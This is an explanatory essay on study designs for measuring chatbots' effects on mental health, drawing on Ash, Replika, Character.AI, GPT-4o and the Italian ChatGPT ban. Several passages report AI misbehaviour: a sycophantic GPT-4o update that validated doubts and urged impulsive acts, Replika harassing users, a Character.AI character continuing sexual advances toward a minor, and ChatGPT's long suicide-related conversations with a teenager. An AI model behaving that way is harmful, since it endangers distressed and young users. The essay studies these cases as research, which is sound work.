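Comparing the same person at different times can change a study's result. Petersen, Douglas and Whitaker (2016), in *Self-controlled case series methods*, describe research on whether some stomach medicines make the heart drug clopidogrel less effective. When researchers compared different patients, those who took both drugs had a 30% higher risk of heart attack. They also died more often from causes unrelated to the heart or blood vessels, which suggests they were sicker to begin with. When the researchers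 compared periods on and off the stomach medicine in the same patients, they found no increase in heart attacks.

But this approach controls only for factors that stay constant. Mood, sleep and grief change from week to week, and they are also common reasons for turning to a chatbot.

### Starting at a low point

People often download a mental health app when they feel unusually bad. Many would feel somewhat better a month later even without it, because a more ordinary month tends to follow an unusually bad one. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it can make a useless chatbot look helpful.

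*Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,284 new users of Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support, for four weeks, with no comparison group. On scales from 0 to 10, average life satisfaction rose from 4.96 to 5.46 and sleep quality from 4.38 to 5.02. Users also became more satisfied with their relationships and left home slightly more often. The improvements were small, between 0.14 and 0.26 standard deviations. Two of the four authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, and the other two have received pay or funding from it.

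The researchers acknowledge that regression to the mean or natural recovery could explain the improvements. A standard formula gives a rough idea of how much:

expected later score = m + r × (x − m)

Here x is the group's starting score, and m is the average score of similar people at an ordinary time. The correlation between the first and second scores, r, is about 0.53 for life satisfaction in the Ash study. The result depends heavily on m, which the study did not measure.

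| Ordinary life satisfaction (m) | Expected after four weeks without Ash | Implied effect of Ash |
|---|---|---|
| 4.96 | 4.96 | +0.50 |
| 6.0 | 5.45 | about 0 |
| 6.7 | 5.78 | −0.32 |

The last row uses the international average that Van Swearingen and colleagues cite. Ash's users are probably less satisfied than that even at ordinary times, so the table isn't evidence that Ash harmed them. But if their ordinary average were only about 6.0, regression to the mean would explain the entire improvement. Surveys from the months before people downloaded the app would show which row is closest to the truth.

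The study also included only people who answered the survey in week four. They had used Ash on 17.7 of the 28 days on average, compared with 12.4 in a random sample of users who were still active that week. Anyone who felt worse and deleted the app is missing. Users who were active on more days improved slightly more, but this may be because people who aren't getting better stop using the app. The season could also have affected the results. Users joined between January and June, so for those in the northern hemisphere the second survey usually came in warmer weather, when people go out more.

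The researchers also asked users whether they had special abilities that others lacked, to check for grandiosity as a possible harm. The average answer hardly changed, from 2.19 at the start to 2.18 later on a scale from 1 to 4. This makes a widespread rise in grandiosity unlikely among people who kept using Ash. It is weak evidence about rare cases, since a two-point rise in 1% of users would have moved the average by only 0.02.

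Regression to the mean is stronger when researchers select people for having bad scores. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of Slingshot's chatbot, admitted only people with at least moderate depression or anxiety. Their symptoms fell by 0.93 and 0.79 standard deviations within ten weeks, several times the improvements in the later study. Some of that may be a real benefit, but this group's symptoms would probably have fallen more even if the chatbot had no effect.

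*Healthcare Utilization, Chronic Condition Management, and Workplace Functioning* (2026) compares active users of Ash with people who signed up but didn't use it. This brings back the differences between people that comparing the same person at different times is meant to avoid. The active users reported better health and fewer problems at work, but they had chosen to be active, and the researchers say the results can't be interpreted causally.

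### Using a chatbot more while getting worse

Reverse causation can make a before-and-after comparison misleading in the other direction, so that a harmless or even helpful chatbot looks harmful.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI. *OpenAI Deliberately Removed Suicide Prevention Safeguards Twice Before Teen's Death* (2025), a summary of their case from when they amended their complaint that October, gives monthly figures for his use of ChatGPT. His chats rose from a few dozen a day in January to 200 in March and 300 in April. The share containing self-harm language rose from 1.6% in January to 11% in March and 17% in April.

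The parents blame a change OpenAI made to the model's rules. According to the *First Amended Complaint*, on 12 February 2025 OpenAI removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and instead told the model to "take extra care in risky situations". Adam's use rose steeply afterwards. If the rule change made the chatbot more likely to keep discussing suicide, it could have caused both the longer conversations and their darker content.

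He may also have been getting worse for other reasons and turned to the chatbot more as his condition worsened. According to the complaint, his grandmother and his dog had recently died when he began to confide in ChatGPT in late 2024, and he told it he had been suicidal since he was about 11. Long-standing suicidal thoughts can't by themselves explain a rise between January and April, but a recent loss or a worsening illness could. His thoughts may instead have stayed much the same while he became more willing to type them, in which case the figures measure his trust in the chatbot more than his distress. More than one of these explanations could be true.

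The size of the rise also depends on what is counted. According to the complaint, OpenAI's moderation software flagged two or three messages a week in December and over 20 a week by April. But 17% of 300 chats a day is about 350 a week, so the summary appears to use a much broader definition of self-harm language. If Adam sent about 36 messages a day in December and 300 a day in April, the share the software flagged stayed at about 1%, even though the number rose a great deal. These figures are rough, because 300 may have been a peak rather than an average. The software also missed clear signs of danger. According to the complaint, it gave a self-harm score of 0% to a photograph from his last conversation that showed he was at immediate risk.

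Daily counts that use the same definition throughout would help separate the explanations, because three monthly figures can't show whether the share jumped in mid-February or had been climbing steadily since before the rule change. Investigators would also need to know when the model that Adam used changed, which may not be the day OpenAI published the new rules. If the change was responsible, self-harm language should have increased around the same time among other users like him. If Adam was getting worse for other reasons, his sleep, school attendance or messages to friends might have changed before his chatbot use did. If he only became more willing to confide, those other signs should have stayed about the same.

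### The hours before a crisis

Epidemiologists have stricter ways of comparing a person with themselves. One is the case-crossover design, which Malcolm Maclure and Murray Mittleman began developing in 1988 to study what triggers heart attacks. *Should We Use a Case-Crossover Design?* (Maclure and Mittleman, 2000) says the design addresses the question "Was this event triggered by something unusual that happened just before?" Researchers check whether each patient was exposed to the suspected trigger shortly before the event, and whether the same patient was exposed during an earlier period of the same length.

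In a hypothetical study, 200 people come to hospital in a suicidal crisis, and researchers know when each crisis began. The researchers check whether each person had a chatbot conversation lasting over an hour in the six hours before the crisis, and whether they had one during the same hours a week earlier.

| | Long chat a week earlier | No long chat a week earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Long chat before the crisis | 40 | 36 |
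| No long chat before the crisis | 12 | 112 |

The 40 people who had long chats both times and the 112 who had none either time don't help, because their exposure was the same in both periods. The estimate comes from the other 48:

odds ratio = b / c = 36 / 12 = 3

where b is the number of people exposed only just before the event and c is the number exposed only in the earlier period. If long chats had no connection with crises, b and c should be about equal. The 95% confidence interval is 1.6 to 5.8, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. Researchers used the same calculation in a study of alcohol and injuries that Maclure and Mittleman describe. Thirty people had drunk on the day of their injury but not the day before, and 12 had done the reverse, which gives a ratio of 2.5.

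An odds ratio of 3 would not show that the chats caused the crises. If 24 of the 36 people opened the chatbot because their crisis was already beginning, leaving them out reduces the ratio from 36/12 to 12/12, or no effect. The same problem affects research on antidepressants. *An Association between Initiation of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors and Suicide* used the case-crossover design with Swedish national registers, but people often start antidepressants when they are getting worse. Sleeplessness can also distort the comparison. Someone who was awake at three in the morning just before the crisis but asleep at that hour a week earlier could have used a chatbot only on the later night, and the lack of sleep may have contributed to the crisis. Researchers could reduce this problem by choosing earlier nights when the person was also awake.

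Maclure and Mittleman write that the design works best when exposure comes and goes, its effect is immediate and brief, and the outcome is abrupt. Chatbot use often doesn't meet these conditions. The most worrying group may be people who talk to a chatbot for hours every night, and they drop out of the calculation. Researchers can keep some of them by defining the exposure more narrowly, for example as a conversation in which the chatbot endorsed a delusion.

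The design also misses slow effects. If six months of nightly chats have left someone isolated, that isolation is present in both periods, so comparing them doesn't reveal it. Immediate and slow effects can also be opposites. Exercise raises the risk of a heart attack for a short time but lowers it over the years, and a chatbot might calm someone for an evening while making them lonelier over months. *The Flares of Low back pain with Activity Research Study (FLAReS)*, a plan for research on back pain, places a case-crossover study inside a cohort study to help distinguish the two kinds of effect. A study of chatbots could use the same design.

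Psychosis often develops gradually, so its onset may not fall within a particular hour or even a particular week. Researchers can compare longer periods instead. A study of soldiers with a viral fever in Korea compared roughly the month before they fell ill with the month before that. But chatbot use has been growing, so the later period will tend to contain more of it even if it does no harm. To correct for this, researchers can make the same comparison in people who had no crisis. If 18 of those people had long chats only in the later period and 12 only in the earlier one, the general rise in use gives a ratio of 1.5. Dividing the original ratio of 3 by 1.5 gives an adjusted ratio of 2.

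### Comparing periods with and without the chatbot

The self-controlled case series, which statisticians developed to study vaccine safety, compares how often an event happens during periods of exposure and during the rest of a person's time under observation. Whitaker, Farrington and colleagues (2005), in *The self-controlled case series method*, illustrate it with ten children who had viral meningitis in their second year. Earlier evidence suggested that one type of measles, mumps and rubella vaccine might cause meningitis 15 to 35 days after the injection. Nine of the children had such a period during the year. Five of those nine fell ill within the 21 days and four in the other 344, so the relative incidence, or ratio of the two rates, was

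(5/21) / (4/344) ≈ 20

Adjusting for age reduced it to 12. A positive result in the wider research led Britain to change the vaccine it used.

In an invented example, 60 people each tried a companion chatbot app for 30 days and went to a psychiatric emergency department once in the same year.

| Period | Days | Visits | Visits per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before trying the app | 15 | 18 | 1.20 |
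| While using the app | 30 | 10 | 0.33 |
| Rest of the year | 320 | 32 | 0.10 |

The relative incidence is 2.2 when researchers compare the app period with all other days, but it rises to 3.3 when they separate out the 15 days before people tried the app. The method assumes that an event does not affect later exposure, but here a visit to the emergency department may have prompted people to try the app. Counting those visits in the baseline would make the app look safer than it was.

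Even the figure of 3.3 could be misleading. The visit rate was much higher just before people tried the app than while they used it. The app may have prolonged a bad period, or people may simply have been recovering from one. The table doesn't show which happened, but it does show that people were at a low point when they started using the app.

Crises can affect later chatbot use in other ways. Parents may take away a teenager's phone, or a newly diagnosed patient may start asking a chatbot about the illness. If such changes are short-lived, researchers can separate out the affected days, as in the table. Lasting changes require more complicated versions of the method.

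Death creates a problem because nobody can know how much a person would have used the chatbot afterwards. This matters less for the case-crossover design, which looks only at the time before the event. For a self-controlled case series, Petersen and colleagues suggest starting observation at the exposure if it happens only once and lasts a fixed time. Researchers used this approach to study sudden deaths after a single course of the drug bupropion. Chatbot use rarely has a fixed length, so the approach would seldom fit. The standard method does work for deaths if the exposure comes from outside the person and researchers can still observe it after the person dies. The weather is one such exposure, and a change that a company makes to every user's chatbot could be another.

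### What daily records would add

Much of the uncertainty comes from not knowing whether distress or chatbot use rose first, and daily mood records can help show the order. *The Case Time Series Design* (Gasparrini, 2021) proposes a way to analyse repeated measurements from the same people, including those that devices collect in real time.

Suppose a woman rates her mood from 0 to 10 every evening and morning for 100 days, and her phone records how long she talks to a chatbot at night.

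| Evening mood | Morning mood after a long chat | Morning mood without one |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 4.5 (40 nights) | 4.0 (10 nights) |
| Good | 6.5 (10 nights) | 6.0 (40 nights) |
| All evenings | 4.9 | 5.6 |

Overall, her mood is 0.7 points lower on mornings after a long chat, but she mostly uses the chatbot on bad evenings. When the evenings are equally good or bad, her mood the next morning is half a point higher after a long chat. A researcher with only the morning ratings would get the direction wrong, and the chatbot would look harmful. Even the full records might not be enough to tell whether it helped or harmed her, because something like an argument after the evening rating could affect both her chatbot use and her mood the next day.

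Exact times matter more for sudden events. If a man's first message of the night describes a panic attack already under way, the conversation that followed can't have started it, though it may have made it worse. If he was chatting about football and panicked an hour later, it's less likely that the panic led him to start the chat. Records of his sleep and his messages to other people would help show what was happening before he opened the app.

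Researchers can study a single person if the event recurs often enough. Maclure used this approach to look for triggers of his father's fainting spells. His mother's diaries recorded 33 episodes over three years, and he compared the day before each one with a day two weeks earlier. Visitors, trips and unusual exertion did not appear to be triggers. The same method would suit panic attacks or repeated self-harm, if the person kept a diary and the chatbot's logs survived. It cannot show whether a chatbot triggered a person's suicide, because that happens only once.

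## Natural experiments from rollouts, bans and model changes

In a natural experiment, an event outside users' control, such as a ban or a new model, changes some people's exposure to chatbots but not others', and researchers compare the two groups. If the change is unrelated to how people feel, the comparison is less biased by the tendency of distressed people to use chatbots more.

Regulators and AI companies have created several natural experiments since 2023. Hospitals, crisis lines and death registries record the outcomes that matter most, but rarely record whether a person used a chatbot. As of December 2026, there appears to be no published study linking a change of model to diagnoses, hospital visits or deaths. Researchers have instead studied programmers' output, app reviews and social media posts.

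### Facebook's spread through American colleges

The best model for such a study is one of Facebook's early rollout. Facebook opened to Harvard students in February 2004 and then to other American colleges, a few at a time, over about two years. Students needed an email address from a college that had joined, so access depended mainly on where they studied. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), the economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin combined the rollout dates with a health survey that many colleges were already running. They found that students' mental health got worse after Facebook arrived, compared with that of students at colleges that did not have it yet. The average effect was about 0.085 standard deviations.

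The effect is small, but it is an average over everyone at a college, including students who never joined and may have had less company because their friends were online.

OpenAI released ChatGPT to much of the world at once in November 2022, so researchers have to look for later events that affected some users but not others.

### Subtracting one change from another

Braghieri and his co-authors used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change over time in an unaffected group from the change in an affected one. In this invented example, a company releases a new model in Spain in April and in Portugal in July. The figures are weekly calls to crisis lines per 100,000 chatbot users.

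| | March | May | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain (new model) | 40 | 52 | +12 |
| Portugal (old model) | 30 | 36 | +6 |
| Difference-in-differences | | | +6 |

The estimate of 6 allows for two things: Spain already had 10 more calls than Portugal in March, and calls also rose in Portugal, where nothing had changed. Comparing the two countries in May alone would leave out the first and give 16, while looking only at Spain would leave out the second and give 12.

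It is correct only if, without the new model, calls in Spain would have risen by 6, as they did in Portugal. If they would instead have risen by 20%, the same percentage as in Portugal, they would have reached 48, and the effect of the new model would be only 4. The data from March and May are consistent with both assumptions, so researchers have to decide which is more plausible.

Researchers can check whether the groups followed similar trends beforehand. In a study of Replika users on Reddit, Yuan and colleagues plotted trends for the year before people joined a Replika forum and saw no systematic divergence. They judged this by eye from smoothed curves, which can hide a sudden change. The study was also not a natural experiment, because people chose when to start. Someone whose partner has just left may join a Replika forum that same week, and a graph of the previous year would show nothing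 unusual.

In a staggered rollout, groups gain access on different dates, as the colleges did. This gives researchers many comparisons, but some can mislead. Suppose a chatbot raises distress by one point for every month of use, and that one school gets it at the start of January and another at the start of April. Between the end of March and the end of June, distress rises by three points at both schools. Subtracting one change from the other gives an estimated effect of zero, although the chatbot is harming pupils at both. Researchers can avoid this error by comparing each school only with schools that don't yet have the chatbot.

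When a change reaches everybody at once, there is no unaffected group to compare with. Researchers can then use an interrupted time series, in which they project the earlier trend forward and look for a departure from it. If weekly crisis calls were at 100 just before an update and had been rising by 2 a week, we would expect 110 five weeks later, and a count of 125 would suggest 15 extra calls. But anything else that happened at the same time could explain the extra calls. For example, GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, shortly before many schools reopened.

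An instrumental variable changes how much people use a chatbot and affects the outcome only through that use. To estimate the effect of use, researchers divide the variable's effect on the outcome by its effect on use. Suppose a ban cuts the share of people using a chatbot from 30% to 10%, and average distress falls by 0.2 points. The estimated effect of use is 0.2/0.20, or 1 point of distress per user. The method would fail if the ban also affected distress in another way, for instance by making people worry about what happened to their private conversations.

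### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023, citing privacy concerns, and the ban lasted four weeks. Everyone in Italy who used ChatGPT was exposed to the ban, and people in similar countries can serve as controls. Economists studied programmers because the code-sharing website GitHub publicly records their activity.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) used Italy's ban on ChatGPT to compare over 8,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France. Among Italian users who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a new software release fell by about half in the first two working days of the ban and then recovered. Their total activity did not clearly change. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) reports that a later version of the same research, using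 four days on either side of the ban, found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of work. *Beyond Code* itself followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks and found that losing ChatGPT lowered productivity by 6.4%.

These studies of the same ban got different results because the researchers chose different outcomes, periods and comparison countries. A study of mental health would involve similar choices. Researchers should publish those choices before they look at the data, so that readers know they weren't picked to give the most striking result.

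Many Italians also seem to have got round the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that after the ban began, Google searches rose for virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country. Use of Tor, software for communicating anonymously, rose too. These data don't show what share of users kept access, but researchers who knew the share could correct for it. Suppose 40% kept access, and average depression scores fell by 0.6 points more among all Italian users than among French users.

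measured effect = share who lost access × effect on those who lost it

0.6 = 0.60 × 1.0

The ban lowered depression by 1.0 point among the people who actually lost ChatGPT. This estimate again comes from the instrumental variable calculation, and dividing by 0.60 increases the uncertainty as well as the effect. A confidence interval of 0.2 to 1.0 would become 0.33 to 1.67.

The correction assumes that the ban had no effect on people who kept access. This is doubtful even for programmers, since Kreitmeir and Raschky think the brief fall in releases probably came from time spent getting around the ban. But Bonabi and colleagues argue that workarounds had little effect on their own results. The corrected figure also applies only to people who lost access. Those who depended most on ChatGPT probably had the strongest motive to keep it, so we may learn least about them from the ban.

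No study seems to have used the ban to examine mental health. Italian hospital records would probably not be sensitive enough to detect an effect on rare illnesses. At the rate used earlier, 26.6 new cases of psychosis per 100,000 people a year, Italy's roughly 50 million adults would have about 1,020 cases in four weeks, and that number would typically vary by about 32 by chance. If 2 million of those adults used ChatGPT (an invented figure) and using it doubled their risk, a ban that nobody evaded would prevent about 41 cases, which is hard to distinguish from chance variation. A survey of users' moods in Italy and France would have been far more sensitive.

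### Replika's change in February 2023

Two months earlier, the same Italian authority had ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content. Replika's parent company responded by removing erotic roleplay for users everywhere, and chatbots that had flirted with users now replied "let's change the subject".

De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. Because the update was worldwide, they had no unaffected Replika users as a comparison group, so they used the same weeks of 2022. The share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points after 3 February 2023 but fell by 1 point after the same date in 2022, a difference-in-differences of 12 points. An unrelated Replika update in June 2023 had no such effect, which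 suggests that users were reacting to this update and not to updates in general.

Posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 4 of 3,072 (0.13%) to 63 of 9,721 (0.65%). This is weaker evidence than the change in tone, because the comparison with 2022 covered positive and negative posts but not mentions of mental health. The number of posts per day had also quadrupled, so different people may have been posting, and moderators had shared links to suicide prevention hotlines, which could have prompted more talk about mental health. When the researchers read 100 posts about serious problems such as depression, they judged that 34 explicitly described a struggle and that 32 blamed changes in Replika. De Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that this part of their research can't establish causation.

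The company's records may allow a better comparison. On 24 March 2023, it let users who had signed up before 1 February restore their old Replika. People who joined in late January probably resembled those who joined in early February, but only the first group could get erotic roleplay back. Comparing the two groups' later health would come close to a randomised trial, though the results would apply to people who had used Replika for a few weeks, not to those who had used it for years.

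The same change can also help by one measure and hurt by another. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025) found that complaints of sexual harassment by Replika peaked at nearly 3% of its Google Play reviews and fell significantly after the company restricted sexual features. Some users stopped receiving unwanted advances, but others grieved the loss of a partner, so measuring only harassment or only grief would give a misleading picture of the change.

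### The changes to GPT-4o

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days from its launch on 13 May 2024. The launch is harder to use as a natural experiment than later changes because ChatGPT was growing so fast. That growth also limits what the Vanderbilt cases can show.

| Date | What changed | Possible comparison group |
|---|---|---|
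| 24–25 April 2025 | A more sycophantic version replaced the old one | Users who received it a day later |
| 27–29 April 2025 | OpenAI changed its instructions, then withdrew it | Users who lost it a few hours later |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 began to replace GPT-4o | Business and university accounts that switched later |
| Mid-August 2025 | GPT-4o returned for paying users | Free users |
| September 2025 | ChatGPT began moving sensitive chats to other models | None that is obvious |
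| 13 February 2026 | OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT | Some business and university users, who kept it until 3 April |

The April 2025 update to ChatGPT most closely matches the fears about sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing it on Friday 25 April, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday to reduce the harm, and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. OpenAI had not announced the change, so people couldn't have started or stopped using ChatGPT in anticipation of it.

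But the exposure lasted only about four days. In a country with 50 million users, at 9 suicides per 100,000 people a year, we would expect about 49 suicides among users in four days. The number would have to rise by about 14, or nearly 30%, to stand out from chance. Slower harms would be even harder to detect, since someone who became delusional in April might not go to hospital until June. The update also combined changes to memory, user feedback and training data, so researchers couldn't attribute an effect to flattery alone.

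In August, the loss lasted longer and many users noticed it. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe GPT-5 rolling out slowly to free users and most paying ones, and later to large business and university accounts. Researchers could compare a university whose students had these accounts with one whose students didn't, much as in the Facebook study, but the delay was short and students could also have personal accounts. On 8 August, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o (quoted in Willison, 2025). He also said a fault had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber" the day before, so some of the first complaints may have been about the fault.

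The following week, GPT-4o became available by default to all paying users, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*. Free users had lost the same model and did not get it back, so they could serve as a comparison group. Subscribers may already have been richer or more attached to ChatGPT. Difference-in-differences can allow for that if the gap between the groups would otherwise have stayed constant. The analysis would also have to count people who subscribed in August to get GPT-4o back in the group they belonged to before the switch.

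From September, a user's choice of model no longer reliably showed which model they were talking to. Wu reports that ChatGPT could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. Two users who both selected GPT-4o could therefore have been talking to different models when they mentioned suicide. Researchers who relied on users' settings would misclassify the kind of conversation they most wanted to study.

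Few people still used GPT-4o when OpenAI retired it on 13 February. In its 29 January announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users chose the model each day. If that means 0.1% of about 900 million weekly users, 900,000 people were still using it. At the general suicide rate, we would expect about six suicides among them in four weeks, and the count would have to reach about 11 to stand out from chance variation. The remaining users were also unusually attached to the model and had two weeks' notice, so any distress could have begun before the retirement. If it did, a study that used early February as its baseline would underestimate the effect.

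Business and university customers are the clearest comparison group, but a small one. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explains that they kept GPT-4o for seven more weeks, though only inside custom versions of ChatGPT. Developers could still reach the model through OpenAI's programming interface, so some determined users may have rebuilt their companion elsewhere, as Italians used Tor to get round Italy's ban.

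### Character.AI's limits on minors

Character.AI stopped allowing users under 18 to hold open-ended conversations with its characters on 25 November 2025, according to *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026). Researchers could compare 17-year-olds, who lost access, with 18-year-olds, who kept it. Hospitals record patients' ages, so many places already have the data needed to compare emergency visits before and after that date.

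Both age groups would need to have followed parallel trends, which isn't certain, since 18-year-olds are often finishing school or leaving home. Evasion is a bigger problem because minors could sign up with a false age. If 10% of 17-year-olds used Character.AI and half of them kept access, only 5% of the age group would lose it. Assuming that users had the same rate of psychiatric emergencies as everyone else, a drop of a fifth among those who lost access would reduce the total for all 17-year-olds by only about 1%. Some of those who lost access would also have moved to another chatbot, so the study would measure the effect of leaving Character.AI, not of giving up chatbots.

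Published research on the limits mostly reports what users say about them. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), some users accepted that minors needed protection from sexual content but objected to losing emotional and creative support too. Some had come to rely on the characters to cope, and wanted time to adjust and something else to turn to. Another user described a character that continued making sexual advances after learning that the user was underage. These accounts are reasons to expect both benefit and harm from the restriction, but they can't show which was more common.

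Of the 2026 studies, *The Day My Chatbot Changed* (Munira and Manikonda, 2026) comes closest to examining model changes and mental health. It matched 210,840 reviews of the Character.AI app to the version available when each was written. Average ratings often moved by about 0.3 stars from one version to the next, and the researchers looked more closely at versions with bigger changes. Negative reviews of those versions contained only slightly more words expressing anger or sadness. Some reviewers mentioned addiction or mental illness, but most complaints were about things like content filters, adverts and login failures. The study did not follow individuals, and its data end in September 2025, before the company's limits on minors.

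### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

The removal of GPT-4o set off a protest under the hashtag #Keep4o, which several researchers have analysed. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English posts from 6 to 14 August 2025. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. The posts came from only 381 accounts, an average of nearly four each.

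*The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) examined 150 posts from the first 48 hours and found expressions of attachment in 78% of the Japanese ones and 38% of the English ones. The study has no unaffected group and no measurements from before the change, although Naito calls the event a natural experiment. Naito stopped collecting after two days because OpenAI kept adjusting GPT-5 without publishing the details, so a longer collection would have mixed reactions to different versions. Wu's later collection has 61,846 posts up to March 2026, but it too contains only posts that used the hashtag.

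None of these studies measured clinical outcomes. People relieved to be free of GPT-4o had no reason to post under #Keep4o, and people in hospital may not have been able to. People also write for an audience, as Lai points out, and may exaggerate their grief to persuade OpenAI. Even a sincere post about crying all morning doesn't show whether the writer became depressed or was already depressed in July. For their *GPT-4o Community Impact Survey*, Duchesne and Xu (2025) asked users more directly about harms from the removal, but both belong to the campaign and prepared the report for OpenAI and two state justice departments. Such a survey can help identify problems worth studying, but it can't show how common they are.

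Many protesters said that the newer models lacked GPT-4o's empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested this by sending the same scripted messages to GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. The scripts covered 14 situations, including grief, panic attacks and a teenager who self-harms. An AI judge on the researchers' own platform scored 2,100 replies on a scale of 1 to 10.

| Quality of replies | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
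|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy could be due to chance (p = 0.115), but the other two qualities changed in opposite directions. Early in the conversation about self-harm, GPT-4o scored 3.6 for recognising the crisis, while GPT-5-mini never scored below 7.8.

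The protesters may still have noticed a real change. Nearly all the empathy scores were close to the top of the scale, which left little room for a difference to appear. The scripted user also had no history with the model and sent the same next message whatever it replied, whereas the protesters missed a companion they felt had come to know them. No patients took part. GPT-5-mini's better recognition of crises might prevent suicides, but only if it leads people to get help, and its weaker scores on advice could matter too.

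### Why losing a companion differs from never having had one

If people feel worse after losing a chatbot, this shows that they were attached to it, but not whether it helped or harmed them. A smoker who quits may be irritable for weeks even though smoking was bad for him, and a widow may grieve for a marriage that was good for her.

The table below gives invented distress scores for three people, on a scale from 0 to 10. The first column shows the distress each person would have had without ever using a chatbot.

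| Effect of the chatbot | Never used it | While using it | Two weeks after losing it | A year after losing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helped | 5 | 4 | 8 | 5 |
| Harmed, but the harm wears off | 5 | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| Harmed, and the harm lasts | 5 | 6 | 8 | 7 |

All three feel worse two weeks after the loss than they did while using the chatbot, so a short study would suggest it had helped them all. After a year, the second person feels better than when using it, so a year-long study would correctly find that it had harmed them. That study would still be wrong about the third, whose distress has risen from 6 to 7. Perhaps he let his friendships lapse while he used the chatbot and now has neither. Only a comparison with the first column gives the right answer for all three.

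In *Understanding the Benefits and Challenges of Using Large Language Model-based Conversational Agents* (2023), Replika users described "post-update blues", lasting from a few hours to a couple of months, during which their companion seemed to have a different personality. A study of a model change should therefore run for more than a couple of months. The 48 hours that Naito studied would capture little beyond the initial distress.

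People can also grieve over a change that makes a chatbot more capable. De Freitas and colleagues randomly assigned 302 users of companion apps to imagine different versions of an update. Those whose companion stayed the same rated their expected mourning at about 14 out of 100. The rating was 21 if the companion became better at understanding language and 40 if it could talk to thousands more users and fall in love with hundreds of them. In another experiment, where the update made the companion cold, expected mourning fell from 51 to 39 if people could return to the original. People may not predict their own feelings accurately. But the results suggest that grief after the switch to GPT-5 would be weak evidence that GPT-5 was worse for its users, or that GPT-4o had been good for them.

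Even for programmers, regaining access to a chatbot may not simply reverse the effects of losing it. Bonabi and colleagues report that productivity fell when Italians lost access to ChatGPT, but the benefit they highlight from its return is a 9.6% rise in knowledge sharing, such as reviewing one another's code.

Whether to count the distress of losing a chatbot depends on the decision being made. A company considering shutting down a companion needs to know how the loss would affect current users, including any grief or suicidal crisis, and whether advance notice or a gradual change would reduce that distress. A government deciding whether children should have companions at all needs to know how children who never had one would fare. The limits at Character.AI could eventually help answer both questions. Researchers can study the effects of withdrawal in teenagers who lost their characters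 in November 2025. They can also compare younger children who reach their teens without access with earlier groups who had it, provided that the younger children don't use another chatbot instead.

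## Randomised tests and what they can detect

In a randomised test, researchers make a change themselves instead of waiting for a natural experiment, and let chance decide who gets it. People who are lonely, sleeping badly or about to fall ill are equally likely to end up in either group, even if nobody has measured those problems. When the groups are large and few people drop out, a clear difference between them is an effect of the change.

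Researchers can randomise access to a chatbot, which version people use, or encouragement to use it more or less. Chatbot trials to date have been far too small to measure an effect on suicide, but they provide evidence about more common outcomes such as loneliness and depression.

### Giving people access

Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez (2026), in *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care*, tested Mindsurf, an app that combines an AI chatbot with a mood diary and guided exercises. They recruited 1,964 Mexican women with at least mild distress through adverts on Facebook and Instagram. They gave a random half free access immediately and made the other half wait six months. Over those six months, the mental health of the women with access was 0.29 standard deviations better than that of the women who waited, an effect about as large as that of psychotherapy or medication.

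The researchers compared everyone they had offered the app, including women who never opened it, with everyone they had not. Comparing only the keen users with the control group would have brought back the differences between people that randomisation removes. In the access group, 87% downloaded the app. Only about 10% were still using it in the last week, but the benefit lasted. At three months, the researchers randomly chose half of the access group to keep the full app for another three months. These women used it 39% more than the other half but were no better off.

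Access to the app also reduced the share of women with severe depression by 2.7 percentage points, a fall of 27%, and the share with severe anxiety by 2.3 points. This is good evidence that such an app does not push many distressed people into severe illness, but these are net figures. Among the 983 women with access, 2.7 points is about 27 fewer cases of severe depression. The app could have prevented 27 cases and caused none, or prevented 40 and caused 13.

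The trial also can't show whether the app affects suicidal thoughts, because its depression measure, the PHQ-8, leaves out the PHQ-9's question about thoughts of death or self-harm. Suicides would be too rare to compare between the groups. At a rate of 9 per 100,000 people a year, the expected number in each group was 0.04.

The control group had responded to an advert for help and then had to wait for it, so the comparison has the same weakness as the Therabot trial's comparison with a waiting list. Mindsurf's maker also restricts the AI to conversations about mental health, and professionals review some of them. The result therefore doesn't show that a general chatbot such as ChatGPT is safe for someone who talks to it all night.

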